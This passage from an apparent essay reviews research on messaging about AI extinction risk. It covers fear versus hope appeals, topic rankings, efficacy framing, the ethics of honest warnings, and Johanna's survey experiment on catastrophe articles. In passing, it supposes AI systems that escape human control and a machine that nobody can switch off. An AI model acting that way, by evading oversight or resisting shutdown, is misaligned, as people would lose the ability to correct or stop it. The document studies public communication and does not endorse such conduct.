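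Among students who had underestimated how many others planned to march, 1.4% of those who learned the actual number turned out, compared with 3.5% of similar students who didn't. Among students who had overestimated, turnout was 7.3% for those who learned the number and 0.9% for those who didn't. In both groups, turnout moved in the opposite direction to students' beliefs about how many others would march.

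These percentages are based on only 37 marchers among 1,234 students. Among students who had guessed too low, 8 of 585 marched with the information and 10 of 288 without it, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of 248 marched with the information and 1 of 113 without it. The two results together are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

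Asha's calculation can't be the whole explanation, because no student could have expected to decide the outcome of a march of about 26,000 people. Cantoni and colleagues found that more public-spirited students were more likely to protest, so some may have gone because they felt needed. Students also thought that a bigger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a violent crackdown. Joining a small march is also a clearer sign of commitment than joining a large one.

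Cantoni and colleagues expect this pattern mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. In a single uprising against a dictator, people may be safer in a larger crowd and therefore more willing to join. The campaign for an AI bill in a democracy looks more like the Hong Kong marches in this respect, but a phone call is much less risky than a march. The researchers also told students how many others planned to come, whereas a text about a past victory doesn't imply that enough people have already volunteered this time.

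Most of the same researchers later studied what happens after a first protest. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend a march. Students who went because of the incentive were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences hadn't changed. Getting people to act once may therefore do more for a movement than persuading them that it will win.

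### Describing AI as something people design

Some advice on how to talk about AI is also meant to counter fatalism. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to talk about social issues, published *Framing the Social Implications of AI* in May 2026. It recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and instead explaining how people can design AI transparently to reduce bias, empower marginalised communities and serve the public.

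FrameWorks Institute says it based the advice on empirical testing and describes the methods in a separate supplement. Its stated aim is to build public understanding, so even a successful test of understanding would not show that the message gets anyone to call a senator. The advice also concerns harms such as bias, which developers may be able to reduce through better design, so it would need a new test before anyone applied it to messages about extinction.

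"People design AI" is true and rules out the idea that the technology develops by itself, but most of those people work for AI companies. A listener could reasonably conclude that the engineers should solve the problem. To show her that she has a role, the message would have to add that laws shape what engineers build and that voters can influence those laws.

### Past wins, a named act and a named target

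An agency message can tell people that similar action has worked before, what to do now and whom to influence. The evidence is strongest for telling people about past successes, which increased real clicks in the protest trial. The meta-analysis by Bigsby and Albarracín likewise found that fear appeals had larger effects when they said the remedy works. Still, the effect on clicks was small and comes from one trial, in which the measured action took only a few seconds.

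Naming an easy act seems to make people feel more capable. In a later experiment, *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (Hart and Feldman, 2016) found that news stories raised readers' confidence in their own ability to take part in politics when the stories included positive information about that ability. But in the earlier experiment, the article that said commenting was easy did not clearly raise interest in commenting. The protest trial can't settle the matter, because it offered every group the same petition and MP tool. Campaigners still have good reason to include a link, because readers can't click through without one.

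The evidence for naming a target, such as an agency or a senator, is weaker. Telling readers that the EPA listens to the public did not clearly increase interest in commenting. In Hart and Feldman's 2016 experiment, stories about unresponsive officials lowered readers' belief that officials would respond, while most other efficacy content had limited effects on readers' beliefs. That belief may be easier to weaken than to strengthen. FrameWorks Institute's *From Protecting the Status Quo to a Vision for Change* (2026), a report on democracy, similarly warns that believing the system is rigged can lead to fatalism.

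A campaign that tells a nurse that AI companies control her senator may make her angry and also convince her that calling the senator is pointless.

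## What have tests of messages about AI risk found?

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, found almost no research on whether articles about AI catastrophe change people's minds. For her dissertation, she ran a survey experiment on this question with 1,200 Americans.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

Johanna randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or they escaped human control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article was more optimistic and highlighted promising efforts to reduce those risks. The mixed article moved from fear to hope, as in Nabi's account of emotional flow.

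| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| **Perceived risk of an AI catastrophe** | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| **Support for a federal AI regulator** | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| **Support for a six-month pause in some AI development** | The fear article had the largest effect |
| **Intention to read more about the risks or discuss them** | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

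The fear article led some people to rate the existential risk from AI as extremely high. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read it chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share who chose 1 was a third as large among the article's readers as in the control group.

Readers also found the fear article less credible than the hopeful one, and this seems to have limited how much the fear article raised perceived risk.

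Johanna asked whether a federal agency should oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Average support was highest after the hope article, but its lead over the other two articles could be due to chance. An automatic summary posted under her results on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless says the hopeful appeal increased support. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.23 or more, so it may have missed a real advantage for one article.

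She then used mediation analysis to examine why the hope article did at least as well as the fear article at winning support for regulation, although it raised perceived risk less. She attributed this to readers' beliefs that regulation would be effective and that the article was credible. Feeling hopeful did not seem to be the reason, and readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support a regulator.

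This fits Witte's emphasis on a trusted remedy better than Nabi's emphasis on feelings. But it has the usual weakness of mediation analysis, since people who already wanted a regulator may have been more inclined to say that regulation works.

Readers' fear was associated with more support for a pause, and their hope with less. This is the closest thing to evidence that hope makes people complacent about AI, but it has the same weakness, since a reader who had always thought the danger exaggerated might feel hopeful and oppose a pause for that reason. Someone who supports a pause less after learning that safety research is going well isn't necessarily complacent either, because the news, if accurate, slightly weakens the case for a pause.

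The two policies may also suit different messages. A regulator is one more safeguard, so people who have just read about promising safeguards have some reason to want one. A pause makes most sense to people who think the safeguards aren't ready. A campaign for the licensing bill might therefore explain how licensing would work, while a campaign for a pause might have to dwell on the danger. One experiment can't establish this, but a campaign could cheaply test messages about its own bill.

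Johanna asked readers to treat her results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it. She said she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical analyses. In the comments, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, pointed out that she had used only one article for each emotion, so something other than emotion could explain the differences.

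One such difference is that, by design, only the hope article described efforts to reduce the risk. If the nurse in Ohio reads that engineers have found a way to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, she may support a law requiring such tests simply because she now knows they exist, even if she feels no better about the future. The article's optimism also came from work already under way, which isn't the same as telling readers that they could help.

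### One victim or many

A second experiment came closer to changing one feature at a time. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested stories about AI risks on 1,794 people and found that stories with an identifiable victim raised concern more than statistical ones. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023, then edited them to match in length and tone.

Bostrom thought the lack of identifiable victims was one reason people neglect existential risk. A campaign can't show a real victim of extinction, but it can describe what would happen to one imagined person, as *The Day After* did for families in the Midwest. The vivid stories about AI showed an effect on concern but not on action. The researchers declined to say whether more concern would be good, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too worried about nuclear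 power.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Many campaigners care more about whether to mention an AI catastrophe at all than about how to describe it. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this in October 2025 by having 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The study used maximum difference scaling. Each participant picked the best and worst messages from 15 sets of four, and so saw every message three or four times. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

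Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did very well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues summarise existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked last or second to last of the six themes for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme's score came from only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower it a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message in which someone described AI as "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". People chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Wording may also partly explain the low score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that themes mattered more than how the messages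 presented them.

The theme of weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly among the oldest participants and Trump voters. This is some evidence against the idea that people reject warnings of extinction because they can't bear to think about death, since weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about world security raised the score. People may find it easier to imagine a terrorist with a biological weapon than a machine that nobody can switch off.

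### Can a ranking show what gets people to act?

A message can rank last in a test and still increase action. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition for the licensing bill without reading any message, while 12% would sign after reading a message about jobs, 11% after one about children and 9% after one about extinction. The extinction message ranks last but still nearly doubles the number of signatures. The actual test had no group that read no message, so it can't show whether the extinction messages would have increased action, reduced it or made no difference.

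The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and O'Keefe's review and Extinction Rebellion's adverts both suggest that people are poor judges of what will influence them.

Average preferences can also hide a small group of enthusiasts. If an extinction message bored 97% of participants and persuaded the other 3% to volunteer, it would probably rank near the bottom, even though it had recruited about 32 people. Trippenbach and colleagues say that members of the AI safety community, including themselves, were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. They regard that community as unusual and warn against assuming that everyone else will respond the same way. Their warning is sensible for a mass campaign, which needs millions of voters to care, but a small protest group may be better off with a message that most people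 dislike.

So the test is decent evidence about which subjects Americans find most compelling, but weak evidence about which would get them to act. Focus groups held by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people can find even the winning theme, jobs, compelling without acting on it. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

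### The environment first, extinction last again

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which ran the protest trial, tested 11 arguments about harms from AI in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. The harms included job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The argument about environmental damage was most strongly linked to willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, even though they are the harm people mention most often without prompting, and extinction ranked last. Social Change Lab described the results in July 2026 in ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, an article urging climate organisers and funders to support campaigns against data centres.

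Two different tests have therefore put extinction at the bottom, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke of wording. They disagree about jobs, which ranked far down in Britain. The comment about retraining might explain this, since a person can find a message about jobs the most compelling of four and still have nothing in mind when asked what she is willing to do politically. The British test also included the environment, which the American one did not, but that can't explain why jobs ranked so low.

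The exact order of the 11 arguments probably means little. If each participant read one argument and the groups were about equal, roughly 300 people read each. The smallest difference between two arguments that groups of that size can reliably detect is about d = 0.23, slightly more than the typical gap between two versions of a message. The gap between the first and last arguments is more likely to be real, but the top result out of 11 is usually partly due to chance, so its lead would probably shrink in a repeat trial.

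Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety, which agrees with van Zomeren's review of protest research. But people who already distrust technology companies may be both angrier and readier to sign things. The result also doesn't rule out that fear had some effect.

If anger does matter, campaigners can still talk about extinction, since they can direct the anger at the companies taking the risk. But that might not get people to act, as the angriest message in the protest trial showed.

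Social Change Lab has a donor with an interest in the trial's result. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's Manifund proposal for funding this research, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's supporters in the previous year. According to ZNetwork, that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. This is no reason to think the trial was biased, but it is a good reason for researchers with other funders to repeat it.

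### Why data centres may be easier to fight

ZNetwork's explanation of the environmental result is more about agency than the environment. A data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and officials willing to approve it, so opponents know whom to lobby and when.

They can also point to victories. In 2021 Meta proposed an enormous data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The council approved the project that December despite a campaign against it. A party opposed to the data centre then won a majority on the council, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of government land that Meta needed, and Meta had given up by July 2022. In the United States, Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centres after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails.

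Comparing messages about different AI harms can't separate how much people care about a harm from whether they can see a way to prevent it. Someone who reads about the water a data centre uses may think of a meeting she could attend next month, while someone who reads that superintelligent AI may kill everyone may not think of anything she could do. The first reader could be more willing to act even if the second is more worried.

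Local opposition to AI data centres was also strong before anybody wrote a campaign message. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, while 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Opponents of the data centres most often gave environmental reasons, along with a lack of community consent. An argument about the environment may therefore have reached people who already agreed with it. Such people were the easiest to move in Hackenburg's petition experiments.

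A successful campaign against data centres would not necessarily reduce the risk of extinction. The company might build in another town, or agree to use less water and carry on. In Uruguay, Google went ahead after scaling down its project and dropping plans to cool it with drinking water. That helps people who are short of water, but it does not make the AI safer.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday harms because they hope the resulting laws will also protect against catastrophe. For example, public anger about chatbots linked to teenagers' suicides could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Governments could later apply the same rules to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. Neither trial measured whether people recruited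 through worries about jobs or water go on to support rules aimed at preventing extinction. Researchers could test this by showing people messages on different subjects and then offering them all the same petition for the licensing bill.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics also object that extinction warnings may draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and false information. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments testing this concern with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harms or as a benefit.

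The headlines about extinction raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. People were already more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is consistent with the two rankings that put extinction last. Hoes and Gilardi let people express as much concern as they liked about every danger, while Trippenbach and colleagues made them choose between messages. An extinction message can raise people's concern about extinction even if they would choose a message about jobs over it.

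The result only partly answers the critics, because an experiment on individual readers can't show how warnings of extinction affect what parliaments debate and newspapers cover. Parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so the warnings could crowd out discussion of other harms even if no reader became less concerned about those harms. They could also have the opposite effect, by bringing attention to AI that campaigners against discrimination can use.

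The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different timelines for the arrival of powerful AI and found that nearer dates did not make them more worried. People may also respond weakly to extinction because it seems far off, but this result suggests that distance in time isn't the main reason. The questions were mostly about jobs, so an experiment on extinction might turn out differently. Still, campaigners shouldn't expect a closer date to worry people much by itself. Perhaps people don't believe the dates, or they believe them but can't think what to do.

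### What the tests varied

These experiments can look like rival answers to one question, but most of them changed different things.

| Test | What differed between the messages | What the researchers measured | Did they vary what the audience could do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Johanna** | Tone, and information about safeguards | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | Only indirectly, through news of other people's efforts |
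| ***If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*** | A single victim or statistics | Concern | No |
| **Trippenbach and colleagues** | Topic | Which messages people preferred | No |
| **Social Change Lab** | Topic | Willingness to act | No, but some topics suggest an obvious action |
| **Hoes and Gilardi** | Extinction, present harms or benefits | Concern about each kind of harm | No |
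| **Menon and Zhang** | How soon powerful AI arrives | Worry, mainly about jobs | No |

The topic rankings, often cited against extinction warnings, don't show whether a campaign that has decided to talk about extinction should sound frightened or encouraging. Johanna's experiment is the only one of the six that bears directly on that choice. It suggests that fear does more to convince people of the danger, and that a hopeful article is at least competitive at building support for regulation.

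None of the six tests compared the same warning about AI with and without evidence that people's own action could help. Researchers could do this fairly simply by writing one message about extinction and one about jobs, then adding to half the copies of each a paragraph explaining how callers had changed a senator's vote. Everyone would get a link to the same real petition.

Finding out whether the extra paragraph helps one topic more than the other would take many participants. Suppose 10% of people sign the petition after reading either message alone, and the paragraph raises this to 12% for jobs but does nothing for extinction. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 7,400 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 30,000 in total. That is more than eight times as many as took part in Social Change Lab's trial. Testing just the extinction message, with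 and without the paragraph, would need about a quarter as many people to detect a two-point rise. This smaller test would be more useful to a campaign that has already settled on its subject.

### Public concern since September 2026

All these experiments took place before public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, so their results may be out of date. In Johanna's control group, only 2% of people gave the risk the highest rating. Some people who would once have dismissed the nurse's message as science fiction have probably since heard similar warnings from several sources.

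Witte's model implies that once more people take the threat seriously, another frightening article adds less and a believable remedy matters more. If the model is right, the fear article's advantage in raising perceived risk should have shrunk since September, and messages about what people can do should have become more useful. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the same articles.

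Greater attention could also change the rankings, because a subject that friends and colleagues discuss every week feels less remote, even if nobody has experienced it. But people who hear a warning constantly may tire of it, as Caldicott's audiences eventually did.

An issue can get more attention without becoming a political priority. Drawing on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In November 2026, two months into the surge, Wiblin said that few people put AI among their top concerns.

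King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use as popularity starts to wane* provides a British baseline from just before the surge. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, and 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of worries about privacy and security. That is a sign of unease about AI rather than fear that it will kill everyone, so a later rise in the figure would not show that extinction warnings had worked.

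The same poll found that 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. This finding concerns what a person can do alone, so it doesn't necessarily show fatalism. Nobody can escape an AI catastrophe by choosing not to use AI, and people who understand that may conclude either that they need a law to protect them or that nothing will protect them.

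## When does a message of hope or control mislead?

By one test, a message misleads people if it leaves them further from the best available estimate than they were before. Suppose the best estimate of some danger is 10%, and a campaigner tells everyone it is 20%. A listener who had thought it was 1% might move to 12%, which is closer to the best estimate. A listener who already thought it was 10% might move to 15%, which is further away. The campaigner was dishonest with both listeners but misled only the second. A speaker who says nothing false can also mislead people by leaving out a fact that would have changed their minds.

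Experts disagree about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so the best available estimate has to include that disagreement. Someone who leaves a talk believing that experts agree on a single number, high or low, is worse informed than before.

### Four kinds of error

People can be wrong about how likely a catastrophe is, how much anyone can change the odds, who can change them, and which actions would help. Both hopeful and despairing messages can cause any of these errors.

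| What people get wrong | A hopeful example | A despairing example |
|---|---|---|
| **How likely it is** | "Scientists have ruled out extinction by AI" | "Every AI researcher knows we'll be dead by 2035" |
| **How far people can change the odds** | "One good law would remove the danger" | "Superintelligence is coming whatever governments do" |
| **Who can change them** | "The engineers have it covered" | "Only a few chief executives have any say" |
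| **Which act would help** | "Delete your chatbot and you've done your part" | "Calling your senator is always pointless" |

A person can understand the danger and still misjudge what they can do about it. The nurse in Ohio, for example, might have a reasonable view of the risk but believe that she can reduce it by switching to a different chatbot.

Tone may also affect beliefs about the danger. Readers of Johanna's hopeful article came away with a lower estimate of the risk than readers of her frightening one, but without an agreed estimate, nobody can say which group was closer to the truth.

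### Does good news make people complacent?

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested whether news of such progress would encourage people to do more about climate change. They gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about how fast the world was cutting emissions. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one. They were also less motivated to cut emissions, and felt no more able to help.

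The experiment is good evidence about the effects of the messages. Hornsey and Fielding's explanation, that the optimistic message motivated people less because they felt safer and calmer, is less certain because the experiment didn't randomly assign those feelings. The comparison with a pessimistic message also can't show that the optimistic message reduced people's initial motivation, since the pessimistic one may have increased it. Hornsey and Fielding's other study, a purely correlational survey of 574 people, found that motivation was strongly related to negative emotions and much less so to hope.

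The experiment showed that readers felt safer after the good news, but not whether it misled them into feeling safer than the facts justified. They had some reason to feel safer, because level emissions are better than rising ones. But carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so the planet keeps warming while emissions stay level. A reader who took "emissions have stopped growing" to mean that warming had stopped would have been misled, even though the statement was true.

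Hopeful messages don't generally seem to make people complacent. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change, including policy support, intentions and behaviour. ("Hopium" is slang for hope that works like a sedative.) On average, 33 attempts to make people hopeful raised engagement very slightly, by d = 0.08. Twelve of these attempts described ways society could deal with the problem, such as new policies or solar panels. Their average effect was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.14, so any average reduction in engagement was probably very small. Results varied between studies, so some messages may have reduced engagement.

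Geiger and colleagues compared hopeful messages with neutral ones where they could, while Hornsey and Fielding mainly compared a hopeful message with a gloomy one. Both results make sense if good news has little effect on people's willingness to act and bad news increases it.

The largest effect in the meta-analysis (0.49) came from two studies of in-depth experiences, such as training courses and computer simulations, but neither study had a control group.

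### Constructive hope and false hope

The basis of people's hope may matter more than its strength. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) asked Americans who believed in global warming what made them hopeful that people could reduce it. The most common answer, from 17% of those who replied, was that nothing did. Others mentioned people's efforts (16%) or growing awareness (15%), and a smaller group trusted God or nature to deal with warming.

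The researchers turned these answers, and a matching set about doubt, into questions for a second survey of 1,310 people. They then examined how four attitudes related to support for climate policy and willingness to take political action.

| Attitude | A statement that measured it | Link with policy support | Link with willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constructive hope** | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
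| **False hope** | We needn't worry, because nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| **Constructive doubt** | Most people are unwilling to take action | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| **Fatalistic doubt** | It's already too late | −0.25 | −0.29 |

The 0.20 means that, among people with the same other three attitudes, someone one standard deviation higher in constructive hope was typically 0.20 standard deviations higher in policy support. Constructive hope was also more strongly linked to willingness to act among those with more constructive doubt, the view that people could solve the problem but weren't doing enough.

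Marlon and colleagues report that people who had false hope also tended to have fatalistic doubt (r = 0.64), even though the two sound like opposites. A person who thinks nature controls the climate can expect a good outcome or a bad one, and either way sees nothing for humans to do.

These results are all correlational and come from 2013 surveys. Someone who dislikes carbon regulations may say that nature will take care of the climate to justify opposing them. The false-hope statements also began "We don't need to worry", so agreeing with one is close to saying that no policy is needed. Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern across more studies, also in correlational data. Hope that rested on denying the problem was associated with less engagement (r = −0.40), while hope about actions people could take was associated with more (r = 0.40).

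Constructive hope isn't necessarily accurate. One of Marlon's statements for measuring it was that the nations of the world will cooperate to reduce global warming, a forecast that may be wrong. A person who believes it might be more willing to join a march than a neighbour who doubts it, but also further from the best available estimate. Researchers call hope "constructive" because it is associated with action, and they would need different evidence to show that the facts support it.

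### Who is supposed to fix it?

*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) describes 12 kinds of argument that people use to justify doing little about climate change while accepting that it is real. One kind, individualism, makes consumers responsible for acting. The paper's example is a campaign by the oil company BP that invited people to calculate their carbon footprint and share a pledge to reduce it.

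People do have some control over their own emissions, so the invitation wasn't false. But it could lead someone to think household choices were the main remedy and to overlook the power of companies and governments to shape those choices. Lamb and colleagues still see value in individual actions, but would rather campaigners explained how these can change social norms and build pressure for regulation.

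The same appeal would be more misleading about extinction by AI. A family that drives less cuts emissions slightly, but a nurse who stops asking a chatbot for recipes has almost no effect on whether a company builds a more dangerous system. In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, makes a related point about everyday uses of AI. People can refuse to generate pointless images, she writes, but that doesn't give them control over the AI in their workplaces and phones.

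Developers can also mislead the public by encouraging people to leave everything to them. Suppose a company announces, "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release, so you can relax." Even if the company does test every model, people can relax only if the tests would detect the danger, the company would hold back a model that failed, and its competitors are equally careful. A listener can easily take the claim about testing as evidence for all three.

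Lamb and colleagues found a similar move in climate policy. When a member of parliament asked the UK government a specific question, the government cited its "world-leading record" and its targets instead of answering.

It can be reasonable to rely on other people. Marlon and colleagues think that, with a threat as widespread as climate change, people need to believe that their representatives will act successfully on their behalf. The nurse could sensibly leave AI safety to a developer if independent inspectors checked its work and could block a release. Without them, she would be relying on the word of a company that profits from her trust. One of Marlon's false-hope statements was that science and technology will solve the problem, which is close to what such a company would promise. The statement's link with lower policy support suggests that these assurances could weaken demand for regulation,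 but a survey about the climate can't establish that.

### "It's coming anyway"

Devlin mainly criticizes the idea that technology simply arrives and society has to adapt. She argues that this idea hides human decisions and makes change seem inevitable when it is a choice.

People choose to pay for data centres, write the code and approve the permits, and they could choose otherwise. But a company in a race may correctly believe that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on. A law or treaty that bound all the companies could have a much larger effect. It is therefore false to say that nobody can stop the race, even if no single company can.

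Despair about the climate often involves the same kind of leap. Lamb and colleagues quote a *New York Times* opinion article whose writer could scarcely imagine the world ending all carbon emissions within five or ten years. That is probably correct, but it is little evidence of whether the world could halve its emissions in 20 years. A reader who gives up on all the other plans because the most ambitious one fails misjudges how much people can change the outcome.

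Campaigners can cause this error too. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, warns that supporters of climate action may delay it by insisting on transformational change and excluding smaller steps. An AI campaigner who tells people that only a worldwide ban would help runs the same risk, unless smaller measures are in fact useless.

Devlin's own message of control also needs checking. She tells readers that they have power through their numbers and their spending, and she points to copyright lawsuits, protests against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to MPs. These examples show that people are acting, but not that they are succeeding. Spending power may also be of limited use, since most people in her own institute's survey doubted that they could easily avoid AI. The campaigns concern copyright, water and privacy, so even their success would not show that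 people can reduce the risk of extinction.

### Do extinction warnings serve the industry?

In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction on the public. He was responding to the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Coxon had accused, along with his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

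Ball thinks the technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding. Calling AI deadly adds to the myth, because it implies that only a genius could have made something so powerful. Like Devlin, he also accuses the companies of presenting technical progress as a law of nature.

If Ball is right, a warning of extinction could mislead people about who can act, even if the danger is real. The nurse might conclude that anything so powerful is best left to the people who understand it.

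People who give these warnings can reply that the story didn't begin in the AI industry and doesn't make the industry look good. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's prophecies, and neither man ran an AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon told the public that his former employers were behaving irresponsibly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should build superintelligence, so their argument would be a poor advertisement for it. Even if someone gains from their conclusion, a critic still has to find a false premise to refute it.

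Ball says the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the debate, not about probabilities. That framing affects whom journalists and politicians listen to. But the nurse also wants to know whether she is in danger, and she can't learn that from the companies' motives. Those motives are a good reason to have someone else check the claim, as regulators do when a drug company reports that its own drug works.

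In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a pause, the digital rights group Fight for the Future issued *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. The group's director, Evan Greer, said that people can't trust the industry to regulate itself but should believe that the technology is dangerous. A company can be right that AI might kill everyone and still be unsuited to writing the rules. Greer wanted Congress to regulate AI strictly, on the advice of independent experts and affected communities, without entrenching the largest companies.

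### Honest or effective?

Campaigners with nothing to sell may also want to choose a message for its effect. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider called this temptation a "double ethical bind" in a 1989 magazine interview. He said scientists owe the public the whole truth, including every doubt, but also want to prevent a disaster. Preventing one takes media coverage, he said, so they have to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest" and added, "I hope that means being both."

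Schneider's opponents often left out the last sentence. The economist Julian Simon also attributed to him advice he had never given, that scientists should consider stretching the truth. In his reply, Schneider (1996) said he had been criticising a media system in which nobody has time for caveats. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at different lengths so that anyone who hears a short quotation can look up the caveats. He also urged scientists to separate the scientific questions of what can happen and how likely it is from the question of what to do about it, which depends on values.

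His critics misrepresented him, but the problem they raised is real. People who hear only the ten-second clip don't see the caveats in the book.

In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014) offer five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a clear account of how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as valuable in themselves and others as means to an end, and they allow communicators to trade off the latter against each other.

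Caution can mislead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published incomplete projections of sea-level rise because scientists were so unsure how the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might break up. Some readers may therefore have underestimated the risk. Similarly, an AI researcher who refuses to give any probability because she can't defend a precise one may leave her audience thinking the risk is negligible. She could instead give a wide range and explain why it is wide.

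In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John rejects the usual assumption that scientists have basic obligations to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. He worries that showing people how scientists produce knowledge may not help them form true beliefs.

Moore (2018) replied with a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would not tell patients they had cancer. Some doctors feared that patients would kill themselves, a fear Moore calls unsubstantiated, and others felt that treatment was futile. Moore took the survey as a reminder that experts often don't trust the public. A campaigner who hides a bleak forecast to keep her supporters cheerful treats them much as those doctors treated their patients. Voters who don't know how bad the odds are can't decide how much to sacrifice to improve them, just as patients can't decide how to spend their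 remaining time if they don't know they are dying.

Honesty doesn't require a speaker to recite every caveat, though. Desmond, in *The ethics of expert communication*, points out that people want a weather forecast they can use, not the equations behind it. Experts always have to choose what to include, and he argues that they can't make that choice by following a rule of transparency.

Desmond's hardest case is James Hansen, who told the US Congress in 1988 that he was 99% confident that the greenhouse effect was causing a long-term warming trend. Other climate scientists complained that he had passed over the uncertainty in the models. Hansen thought his claim was accurate because carbon dioxide had risen so much that it was bound to affect the climate. He turned out to be right about the warming, but that doesn't show that the evidence in 1988 justified 99% confidence.

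Overconfident warnings can also damage the credibility of later speakers. In January 2015, forecasts of up to three feet of snow led New York City to shut its roads and public transport, but less than a foot fell. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating the Value and Values of Science* describes how the radio host Rush Limbaugh used the mistake to mock climate models. A campaigner who says humanity will be extinct by a particular year risks discrediting later warnings in the same way.

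Speakers can frighten people honestly. McQueen (2018), in *Wages of Fear*, draws on Aristotle to defend what she calls "civic fear", which gives people a sense that they can act and invites them to deliberate about how. She thinks campaigners should learn to use fear more responsibly instead of replacing it with hope.

### Two sentences rewritten

A hopeful campaigner would mislead people by writing, "AI companies take safety seriously, so if we all use AI responsibly, we'll be fine." She makes a confident forecast that nobody can support and suggests a task that would barely affect the risk of extinction. An accurate version would be: "AI companies test their systems for some dangers, but experts disagree about how much risk remains, and voters can press for a law that requires independent checks."

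A despairing writer might say, "Superintelligence is inevitable, and it will kill us all." The writer is treating two open questions as settled and leaving out everyone who could affect the answers. The writer could instead say, "Some AI researchers think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, others think the danger is tiny, and governments could still restrict the companies building it."

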